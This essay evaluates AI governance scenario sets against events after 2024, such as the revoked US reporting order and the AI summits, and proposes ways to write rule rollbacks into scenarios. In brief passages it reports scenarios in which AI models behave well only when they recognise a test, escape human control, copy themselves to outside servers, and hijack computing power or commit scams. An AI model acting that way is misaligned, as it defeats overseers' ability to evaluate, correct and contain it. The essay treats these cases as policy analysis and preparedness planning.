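Analysts already have criteria for judging scenarios before events unfold. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on making scenarios more diverse, lists plausibility, internal consistency, relevance and challenge, and adds that the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than just vary one base case. A set can meet all these criteria when it is published and still leave its users unprepared. The four tests below can be applied only once there is a record of events.

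An event passes the *inclusion* test if any scenario in the set contained it. In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments privatised gas and electricity and opened both markets to competition, which had a large effect on energy supply. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that none of the scenario exercises of the time considered this possibility. The scenarios differed in economic growth and fuel prices, which are easy to enter into a model. The case is similar to the weakening of AI rules because in both a government changed its own role.

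A set of scenarios passes the *direction* test if things moved the way they move in the scenarios, even if none of the scenarios contains the particular event. Seven of the energy exercises gave full figures for demand, and the actual trend fell within their combined range. The government's projections of 1995 and 2000 varied too little to contain the trend on their own.

The *cause* test is whether things moved for the reason the scenario gave. British emissions from energy fell between 1990 and 2010, and most scenarios written after 1997 projected a fall caused by climate policy. Much of the actual fall came from recession, the decline of heavy industry and a switch away from coal to clean up local air. A scenario can still be useful when it gets the cause wrong. In 1982 modellers in Birmingham took nuclear power out of their model and found that gas filled the gap, although experts then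 thought gas too valuable to burn in power stations. Gas did boom in the 1990s, mainly because of air pollution, and anyone who had studied the "no nuclear" scenario would have been less surprised.

A set of scenarios passes the *plan* test if a plan tested against it would have coped with the event. Sarma and colleagues describe a strategy that copes as flexible enough to pursue different objectives, adaptable to developments nobody anticipated, and robust to shocks. They also observe that preparing for inconvenient scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. So a set can fail on inclusion and still pass the plan test if a different misfortune leads planners to the same precaution. This result should probably count the most, because people write scenarios to test plans.

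### A British plan that depends on Washington

Suppose that early in 2024 an official in London decides that Britain doesn't need its own reporting law, because Biden's order already requires American developers to tell the US Commerce Department about their training plans and safety tests. British officials would ask the US government for summaries and use them to choose which models to examine. The official then tests this plan against the five British scenarios.

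| Scenario | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers build dangerous agents out of smaller systems, probably below the size at which anyone has to report |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Rival governments may stop sharing, and the main harm is unemployment, which safety tests don't measure |
| AI 'Wild West' | Some of the most advanced models come from authoritarian states, whose developers don't report to Washington |
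| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Reports arrive, but the AI may have behaved well only because it recognised a test |
| AI Disappoints | The plan works, though there is less to report |

Four of the five scenarios expose a weakness, but none exposes the assumption that the duty to report would stay in force. That assumption failed on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order.

Whether the official would have coped depends on how they repaired the plan. One sensible repair is to arrange for British testers to examine models by direct agreement with the companies. This would have worked well, since several national institutes were still testing models together in August 2025. Another is to negotiate a firmer sharing agreement with Washington, which is the natural response to the low scores for global cooperation. This would have been wasted effort, because an agreement can only secure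 reports that Washington still collects. The set of scenarios partly passes the plan test.

None of the paper's scenarios includes a repeal, though the wildcard, Global Dissonance, comes closest. The paper also doesn't state whether rules would become stronger or weaker.

The scenarios only partly capture why the reporting duty ended. Countries in AI Disrupts the Workforce race to develop AI before their adversaries do, and Trump gave a similar motive in January 2025 when he named American dominance in AI as the government's new aim. But Biden faced the same rivalry with China and introduced the duty, so rivalry alone can't explain why it ended when it did. The change of president explains that, and the scenarios contain no election.

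The same scenarios are more useful for testing a plan that relied on the summits. Global cooperation scores only 1 or 2 out of 5 in four of the five scenarios, so an official waiting for the summits to agree on thresholds for severe risk would have looked for another route. The deadline for the thresholds did pass without a result. However, GO-Science also recommends stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" policy in every scenario. An official who followed that advice and judged progress by the number of signatures would have thought the policy was succeeding by 2026, and nothing in the scenarios would have prompted them to check what had been signed.

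### How the other sets score

For the United States, the event is that the federal government stopped requiring reports from developers and adopted a new aim. For the summits, the event is that the series continued but access and growth displaced safety. "Not stated" means that the scenario has too little detail to judge.

| Set | Record | Inclusion | Direction | Cause | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
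| UK, five scenarios | US | No | Not stated | Partly | Partly |
| | Summits | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| OECD, four | US | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Partly |
| | Summits | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| JRC, four | US | No | No | No | Partly |
| | Summits | No | No | No | No |
| Berkeley, two | US | No | Not stated | No | No |
| | Summits | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| *Outside the count:* Intelligence Rising | US | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
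| | Summits | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| *Outside the count:* Kokotajlo's forecast | US | No | No | No | No |
| | Summits | No | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The OECD's "yes" for the summits should count for less because its four quadrants cover every combination of the two priorities, safety and access, so one of them was bound to fit. The New Delhi declaration almost perfectly fits the quadrant in which access wins at the expense of safety. The OECD still deserves credit for its choice of axes, since it had identified safety and access as goals that might compete four months before the Paris summit.

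The JRC scenarios concern European government, so comparing them with American events is a harsh test. They get a "no" for direction because rules on technology grow in three of the four. They match European events little better, since none contains a postponement like the EU's delay of its high-risk rules. They get a "partly" for the plan because of Private Algocracy, where the rules protect nobody. A planner who had taken that scenario seriously would want a fallback that didn't depend on the law.

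In Berkeley's Quantum Leap scenario, great powers consider sharing quantum computers with their allies. This loosely resembles the US withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, though the reasons differ.

The storyline closest to events comes from the game Intelligence Rising. Its players saw international agreements break down when the White House changed party. The actual cause was the same, but the rule that was weakened was domestic. The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because facilitators ran 43 games and some were likely to include something that later happened.

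The Center for AI Policy's forecast, written two days after the 2024 election, correctly predicted both the rollback and the new aim, so much of the rest was foreseeable once the winner was known. Authors in 2023 couldn't have known the winner, but a set of scenarios can include both results.

### What the authors got right

Several sets of scenarios describe a world much like the one that followed, even where no rule is weakened. Countries and companies race, cooperation is weak, and safety loses out to other aims. At least two British scenarios and one wildcard, the OECD quadrants without safety, and many Intelligence Rising games are set in such a world.

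Some of the scenarios' details resemble later events. In AI 'Wild West', a turning point in 2025 is that AI products from authoritarian states go on sale worldwide and win customers through "competitive pricing" and advanced capability. GO-Science notes in its 2026 update that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on training. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and hijack computing power in pursuit of their goals. Models behaved similarly in 2026 when they broke into real companies' systems, although they did so during security tests and came from large developers, not open-source ones.

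The British team deserves only limited credit for including rivalry between the US and China, because that rivalry was already in the news when the team was writing. GO-Science mentions an American ban on investment in Chinese AI that was due in 2024. Assuming that the rivalry would continue would have been enough to get this part right.

### Two simple baselines

That suggests comparing the sets with two forecasts that take no skill, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the recent trend. By the count used earlier, the United States had two federal rules at the end of 2024, one on developers' reports and one on safeguards for agencies' own AI. Neither existed at the start of 2023, so the trend was about one new rule a year. The last column adds the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

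| Date | Federal rules | If nothing changed | If the trend continued | Federal plus state rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| End of December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Early December 2026 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The "no change" baseline predicts the federal total much better than the trend baseline. It is exactly right on the first and third dates and off by one on the second, while the trend is off by two on both the second and third. But this accuracy is misleading, because first the chip export rule and later the chip licences replaced the reporting duty in the count. Both baselines assume that the two rules in force at the end of 2024 survive, but one of them, the reporting duty, was gone at all three dates.

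The trend matches the combined federal and state total at every date. The match is a coincidence, since the state laws replaced only part of the federal duty, but someone in 2026 could use these three numbers to argue that American AI regulation had followed the trend exactly.

The summits allow a similar comparison, using the rates of safety and opportunity terms per 1,000 words in the declarations.

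| | Actual rate | If unchanged since Seoul | If the trend from Bletchley to Seoul continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms, Paris | 9 | 24 | 19 |
| Safety terms, New Delhi | 0 | 24 | 14 |
| Opportunity terms, Paris | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Opportunity terms, New Delhi | 16 | 7 | 13 |

Here the trend comes closer in three rows out of four and gets the direction right, though safety fell much further than it implied. The trend is fragile because it rests on two summits. A forecaster who counted the Seoul ministers' statement instead of the leaders' declaration would have seen hardly any decline. The British team finished before the Seoul summit, so it had no trend to extend.

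None of the four written sets of scenarios clearly beats the baselines on what would happen to domestic rules. They do better on the plan test. The official in London who tested the reporting plan against an unchanged world would have found no weaknesses, whereas testing it against the British scenarios turned up four.

### Three dates

The date of a review sometimes decides its result. In 2007 some climate researchers argued that carbon emissions were growing faster than in most of the scenarios with the heaviest use of fossil fuels. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* covers 1990 to 2018 and finds that emissions stayed close to the medium scenarios in each series. Emissions grew faster in some years than in others, and the earlier researchers were writing during a period of fast growth. A later review can also make a scenario look better.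 Jefferson (2022), who looked back over fifty years of Shell's scenarios, reports that the oil company was considering solar energy from 1974, which a reviewer in 1984 would probably have called a mistake.

The table applies the same check to four ideas from the AI scenarios.

| Idea | January 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules keep growing (JRC) | Wrong for developers' federal duties | Still wrong there, but right for California and New York | Also right for chip exports |
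| Countries race and cooperate little (UK) | Fits | Fits, after the US and UK refused to sign in Paris | Fits less well, after the New Delhi endorsements and the US-China talks |
| Safety loses priority (OECD, Intelligence Rising) | Fits Washington | Fits Washington and Paris | Fits New Delhi, and Washington less well since it asked for early access to models |
| London can rely on American reports (the plan) | Fails | Fails | Fails, though state laws and voluntary access offer partial substitutes |

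None of the four sets of scenarios contained the repeal, which was still in force in December 2026, so the main verdict is the same on all three dates. The other verdicts change. In January 2025 the JRC scenarios appeared to have the direction of rules backwards, but by December 2026 that criticism applied only to one government and one kind of rule. The British scenarios' gloomy view of cooperation looked most accurate in the winter and spring of 2025 and has looked slightly too gloomy since.

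The British and JRC scenarios run to 2030, so the assessment of them could change again. The next president takes office in January 2029 and could restore the reporting duty within days. An end state for 2030 in which American developers report to their government would then be correct, even though the duty had been missing for four years. The official in London would have received no reports during those years, which is why storylines need judging as well as end states. GO-Science's 15 turning points can already be judged, because it dated them to 2025.

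Trutnevyte and colleagues ended their review with exercises from 2002, partly because later ones were too recent to assess properly. By that standard, only Berkeley's set, which looked ahead to 2025, is ready for a full assessment.

### Hindsight

Anyone who picks tests after the event can pick ones that a set of scenarios is sure to fail. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025), a paper on checking scenario projections against what happened, recommends writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, so that nobody can adjust it later to improve the score. But a plan made in advance can also go wrong. The plan to rely on American reports, for example, depends on the rule that was dropped.

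The score depends on the plan being tested as well as the set of scenarios. Suppose the official in London had proposed in 2024 to buy AI only from American companies, assuming that nobody else would offer anything as good for less. AI 'Wild West' would have been a clear warning, and the British set would have earned a "yes". A fair review would therefore use several plans that people really had at the time.

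Luck also plays a part. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, the reporting duty would probably have survived, and the same sets without a repeal would look sound today. It is therefore unfair to blame authors for not foreseeing Trump's victory. A fairer question is what they could have included with the knowledge they had. Trutnevyte and colleagues use the term "unexpected knowns" for possibilities that everyone knew about but few took seriously, such as gas power stations in the 1980s. The election date was public, as was the fact that Trump and Biden had issued different kinds of AI orders.

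GO-Science has judged the British set more favourably. For the 2026 update, it reviewed the uncertain factors it had chosen in 2023, decided that they "still captured the main uncertainties", and kept them with small changes. The update describes American policy as having moved from putting safety first to a "growth-first" approach, so GO-Science knew about the reversal and still thought the original factors adequate. It has a reasonable case, because it was asked about the future of AI as a whole, and over those three years the growth in what AI can do mattered more to most British departments than an American reporting duty. The set is nevertheless weaker on questions about rules than on questions about jobs.

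### Why four sets are not four pieces of evidence

The lack of a clear repeal in four written sets may not amount to four separate failures, because authors who write in the same years read the same news and often one another's work. This can narrow the range of futures they cover, as happened with British energy scenarios. After the government published a single forecast in 1978, environmental groups and researchers responded with alternatives. The government took account of them in its 1979 update, but the update covered a much narrower range of futures than the debate had, according to Trutnevyte and colleagues. The widest coverage came from putting different organisations' scenarios side by side.

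A standard formula estimates how much evidence this kind of overlap removes. If *n* sets have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sets. With four sets and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6. The true correlation is unknown but may be lower, since the JRC and Berkeley teams started in 2017, the OECD presented its scenarios in 2024, and the groups had different concerns.

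The events also overlap, because the revocation of Biden's order, the end of the chip rule, the safety institute's new name and the American stance in Paris all followed from one election. A set of scenarios that missed the election's consequences would miss all four, while a set with one scenario in which a new president reversed course could have matched most of them. The summits are partly separate from the election, because France had begun planning a broader agenda before the American vote. The two years since January 2025 therefore provide little more than one or two large tests of scenario authors.

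## Why rollback was left out, and how to include it

Scenario writers may have left out repeals because they had good reason to expect AI rules to tighten, or their methods may have excluded reversals without anyone judging them unlikely. Whoever writes the next set of scenarios needs to know which, because argument can correct a mistaken expectation, but if the method was at fault, they will have to change how they build scenarios.

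### The case for expecting rules to tighten

None of the sets spells out why rules should tighten, but ideas scattered through them fit into a simple argument:

1. AI becomes more capable.
2. More capable AI does more harm.
3. Harm leads people to demand rules.
4. Governments keep the rules they adopt.

If all four are true, AI rules become stricter over time.

It is hard to dispute that AI is becoming more capable. The June 2026 edition of GO-Science's scenarios cites tests of the longest software tasks that leading models can finish on their own about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180. These tests cover only some kinds of work, but the argument requires only that AI keeps improving, not that it improves this fast.

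The link between capability and harm is looser. GO-Science scored each 2026 scenario from 1 to 5 for capability and for security, where a high security score means that people keep control of AI and misuse is limited. The two scenarios with the least capable AI score 4 and 2 for security, while Augmented Growth, which has more capable AI, scores 5. Defenders also use AI, for instance to find and fix software flaws. The best reply is that the worst possible harm still grows with capability, even if everyday harm doesn't. A model that can help design a virus is more dangerous than one that can't, even if people rarely misuse it. So the premise holds in a weaker form, as a claim about extreme risks.

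Harm probably leads people to demand rules. Even in 2024, most Britons thought AI regulation was lagging behind the technology, according to an Ipsos survey that GO-Science cites. But these demands don't always become law. After AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, the US federal government appears to have imposed no binding duty on developers.

More capable AI also makes rules harder to keep. If a model could speed up medical research or give an army an advantage, a month of compulsory testing delays far greater benefits than it did when the model could only draft emails. In Take-Off, the 2026 scenario with the most capable AI, states behave more recklessly because even a small lead could leave a rival "blind and defenceless". A big enough disaster could plausibly overwhelm this pressure, but then rules would tighten only in scenarios that contain a disaster, and a law passed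 in alarm may lose its support once the alarm fades.

Only the premise that governments keep the rules they adopt bears on repeal. Even if the other three were certain, they would show that governments continue to add rules, not that they never remove any. Governments have a mixed record of keeping AI rules. The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act but not repealed it, and California's frontier AI law has survived White House opposition. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and his AI Diffusion Rule less than four. Much depends on how many people must agree to a repeal. A president can revoke an order alone, but repealing an EU law requires the approval of the Parliament and most of the member governments.

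Most of the leading AI developers are American, so an executive order that the president could revoke alone covered most of the companies that mattered. Executive orders are peculiar to American government, and AI rules elsewhere are more often laws.

The argument is stronger as a claim about the long run. Rules may well be stricter in 2040 than they were in 2024, even if governments repeal several before then. But that doesn't help an official whose plan needs a particular rule to be in force in 2027.

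### What the methods explain

Authors have documented some features of their methods that could have kept repeals out. Whether those features actually did so is mostly an inference.

| Explanation | What the authors document | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-off writing | GO-Science excludes new action by the UK government | The habit spread to other governments in the stories |
| Official sponsors avoid naming parties | Nothing | Civil servants saw the subject as too political |
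| Axes run from weak to strong | The OECD and British axes describe final situations | Authors overlooked paths that rise and then fall |
| Few scenarios per set | GO-Science cut 32 combinations to five | A reversal was among the futures lost |
| Drafting in 2023 | The dates of the British work | The run of new rules shaped what people expected |

The clearest evidence that scenario writers can leave elections out on purpose comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that published AI scenarios in July 2025. Its team began with 25 factors, including the 2024 US presidential election, which it expected to "significantly shape the geopolitical and regulatory landscape". The team left the election out of its nine core factors because it was "upstream", meaning that it acts mainly through other factors, such as rivalry with China. This sensibly avoids counting the same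 influence twice, but it also removes an ordinary occasion for undoing rules, and none of the nine core factors covers domestic regulation.

One of the nine yes-or-no factors is whether a binding international agreement on AI safety exists, so a treaty that collapsed looks the same as one that nobody signed. Adding a third possibility, "signed and later abandoned", would have separated the two cases and raised the number of combinations from 2⁹ = 512 to 2⁸ × 3 = 768.

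The Centre also says it left out plausible futures. It aimed for no more than ten scenarios so as not to overwhelm readers. It dropped the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". A scenario in which rules are weakened could easily be cut for a similar reason, though no team reports having discarded one.

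The evidence on political parties is thin. The 2026 British scenarios mention "populist parties" twice, both times as campaigning against the use of AI. No party campaigns for looser rules. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops, and every page of the report carries a notice that it is not government policy, so the authors may have avoided describing what a future government might repeal. But the Centre is not a government body, and the only party its stories name is the Chinese Communist Party, which has no rival for power. Leaving out parties that compete in elections may simply be a convention of scenario writing.

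### How a modest risk adds up

Leaving out reversals would do little harm if they were very rare. In a made-up example, a rule faces two changes of government, and each new government has a 30 per cent chance of undoing it. If the two decisions are independent, the rule's chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one rollback is 51 per cent.

Now suppose that if the first new government undoes the rule, the second has an even chance of restoring it.

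| What happens | Probability | Rule in force at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments keep the rule | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Yes |
| The first keeps it and the second undoes it | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | No |
| The first undoes it and the second restores it | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | Yes |
| The first undoes it and the second leaves it undone | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | No |

The rule is in force at the end in 64 per cent of cases, but in 15 per cent it had been missing for a whole period of government. Readers who looked only at the end state would miss this gap.

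The 51 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If both governments would always make the same decision, the chance of a rollback is only 30 per cent. If each of the two elections has only an even chance of changing the government, the risk at each falls to 15 per cent, and the chance of at least one rollback is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent.

### Four questions for each turning point

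Authors can repair an existing set without starting again. At each turning point in a story, they ask:

1. Which rule now in force could someone withdraw?
2. Who could withdraw it, and who else would have to agree?
3. What protection would remain?
4. Could a later government restore the rule, and how quickly?

Many turning points will need no change, because no important rule is at risk. British departments already adapt the scenarios in other ways. The health department took three of the 2026 stories, assumed highly capable AI, and extended each further into the future to test its own plans.

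Augmented Growth is a good scenario to repair because much of it depends on rules. By 2030, AI can do most of a remote worker's work, and the economy is booming. Dangerous incidents have led allies to agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. The allies include the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Some countries comply only partly, and others suspect them of cheating. In most jobs, laws and customs keep people involved in the work that AI does.

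The 2026 edition doesn't list turning points as the 2023 edition did, so the three below are reconstructed from the description of 2030.

| Turning point | Rule at risk | Who could withdraw it | What remains | Could it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After dangerous incidents, allies adopt safety standards | Tests for the most capable systems | A US president, if no law requires the tests | The other allies' standards and the companies' own checks | Quickly, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public |
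| Firms adopt AI widely and the economy booms | Duties to keep a person involved in decisions | Parliaments or regulators, under pressure from employers | Liability for damage and professional codes | Slowly, because workers have lost skills they no longer use |
| Countries suspect each other of cheating | The agreement that people take part in most military uses of AI | Any government that signed it | Each country's own military rules | With difficulty, because rivals would have to return to it together |

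The first row could become a story like this. In 2027 the allies adopt the standards, and the American president joins without asking Congress to pass a law. In January 2029 a new president withdraws, arguing that American companies wait for test results while other countries cheat. The remaining allies keep the standards, but American companies develop the leading systems in this scenario, so the allies can test only what those companies agree to show them. After another incident in 2030, the president rejoins. The end state is the one GO-Science wrote, with the highest score for global cooperation, but Britain has gone more than a year without assured access to test results.

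A British ministry that buys AI for hospitals may plan to rely on the allies' shared tests. This version, unlike the original, gives it a reason to instead require suppliers in its contracts to let British testers examine each model, regardless of American rules. The clause costs little and is useful even if no president withdraws.

The same questions can improve emergency plans. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an AI model that copies itself to rented computers. They ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers the government would need to shut the model down. A planner could also ask whether an earlier government might have given up those powers.

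Because the British scenarios are policy-off, this fix changes only what foreign governments do. Officials can ask the four questions about British rules in a separate exercise, without changing the scenarios.

### The British edition of June 2026

GO-Science published its new edition on 15 June 2026, seventeen months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The introduction mentions the American shift to a "growth-first" approach, but no government in the five storylines repeals, suspends or weakens an AI rule it had adopted. Action by the UK government is still out of scope.

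Three passages come fairly close to describing rollback. In Take-Off, safety loses priority during an arms race, and regulation does little to slow the spread of AI. In Open Frontier, Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. In the outlook to 2040 for Augmented Growth, the legal and social reasons for keeping people involved in AI's work "may no longer apply" to more and more jobs. That could mean that governments repeal the laws, or that the laws remain but cover fewer jobs.

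An annex compares the new scenarios with those of 2023 and explains which stories GO-Science merged and why it changed some scores. For example, the safety score for the story that became Take-Off fell from 4 to 1 so that the new version could include AI that escapes human control. The annex doesn't discuss whether any government has weakened its rules since 2023.

Another annex may help explain the gap. In it, GO-Science assumes that regulation has not prevented the widespread use of AI in any scenario. If rules never stop anything important, removing them doesn't change the plot, so an author has little reason to write a repeal. Legal limits do have some effect, though. In Slow Burn, they are one reason organisations give AI little freedom to act.

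The advice on preparing for shocks has hardly changed either, and it includes the same three examples as in 2023. GO-Science could have added the withdrawal of a foreign rule as a fourth in one line, and by then it had a real case to cite.

### The Centre for Future Generations' set

The Centre worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Experts saw a first draft in September 2024, before the US election, but the team revised the text after Trump's victory. The scenarios therefore fall outside the cut-off of 31 December 2024.

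*The future of AI*, the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, sorts them by how fast AI improves and how many actors develop it, so regulation is not a main axis here either. But the format makes reversals much easier to write. The full stories, in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), unfold almost year by year, each of the five scenarios has two endings, and every government is free to act.

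Rules clearly loosen in both endings of the scenario "Diplomacy." An AI model, Nova, copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft. In early 2029, after further warnings from a developer, the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public.

In the ending Licensed Utopia, researchers find better ways to prevent misuse, and both governments partly relax their bans. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that limits how capable a private company's models may be. They raise the limit in September 2032 but suspend new licences after somebody tries to steal a model. This is a good example of governments both loosening and tightening rules. Some of the loosening is sensible because the technology has become safer.

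The other ending, Unstable Pause, is closer to what happened in Washington in 2025. The head of an AI company tells a newly inaugurated US president that the pause is holding back economic growth and the country's lead over China. The president approves a twelve-month pilot in secure government data centres, and China follows within days. The rollback is mild because companies still can't release the models to the public, but the reader knows who weakened the rule and why.

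The meeting's date, July 2031, is odd, though, because American presidents normally take office in the January after an election, which would be 2029 or 2033. Either this president took over in the middle of a term or the date is a mistake. A mistake would fit with the decision to leave elections out of the core factors.

Two more passages, both in the scenario Take-off, may describe rules being loosened. In the first, the EU's latest code of practice for AI is more lenient towards open models than closed ones, as part of an effort to simplify regulation, but the previous version may have been just as lenient. In the second, a US president offers to remove legal obstacles to the use of AI if a company releases its best model. The company releases it, but Özcan and colleagues don't mention any law changing as a result.

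A coder should exclude two cases that resemble rollback. In Silicon Blackmail, AI companies threaten to withdraw from Europe until the EU weakens its plans for stricter data protection, but those plans were only proposals. In Decentralised Mayhem, "rollback is impossible" refers to AI models already on the internet.

| Question | UK, June 2026 | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule does someone withdraw? | None | Part of a ban on deploying the most capable models |
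| Who withdraws it? | Nobody | The US and Chinese governments |
| What remains? | Not applicable | Use only in secure data centres |
| Can it return? | Not applicable | Partly: treaty members suspend licences in one ending, and governments plan to revisit the pause in the other |

The Centre's set does much better, but none of its ten endings has a new government repeal a domestic AI law that was already in force when the story began.

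The comparison suggests that repeals were missing more because of policy-off writing and the focus on end states than because of the year of drafting. If drafting in 2023 had been the main cause, the British team should have included a reversal in 2026, when it knew about one. It kept its method and again included none. The Centre, which let governments act and told its stories by date, included several. This evidence is modest because there are only two sets of scenarios, from very different organisations.

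### What reversals cost

Adding a possible reversal at every turning point would make a set of scenarios too large to use. If each of five scenarios has three turning points, and a rule can be kept or reversed at each, there are 2³ = 8 versions of every scenario and 40 in all.

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to judge 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, but their pilot had enough staff time for only 13. Their design has 32 scenarios, eight for each of four types of threat, so a full assessment would need 65 × 32 = 2,080 judgments. Adding another yes-or-no axis for whether a government had withdrawn a key rule before the crisis would double that to 4,160.

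Mengesha and colleagues think it is risky to save effort by hand-picking a few scenarios. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a set used for US emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the preparations. They recommend choosing the axes openly and in advance, so that readers can at least see what a set leaves out. A team that can't include a regulation axis could follow this advice by stating that its scenarios assume no repeals.

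Adding one reversal to each scenario would take less work. The five scenarios would then have ten versions, the most the Centre thought its readers could manage. Writing a single shock, such as "the US withdraws its testing rules", and applying it to all five would take even less work.

Reversals can also make a scenario less clear. In Augmented Growth, people work alongside AI under shared safety standards. If those standards disappear for long, the scenario may come to resemble Take-Off. When a plan then fails, officials may not know whether the technology or the repeal caused it. They can avoid this by testing the plan first on the original scenario and then with the reversal added.

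Political sensitivity is harder to deal with. A government report in which the next government scraps safety rules could look like an attack on the opposition, and one in which an ally scraps them could annoy that ally. Writers can avoid naming politicians or the parties that compete in elections, as the Centre did. They can also give the repeal a reasonable motive, such as the cost to small companies or a test that no longer detects anything. Some rules should be repealed, so at least one scenario in the set should include a repeal that turns out well.
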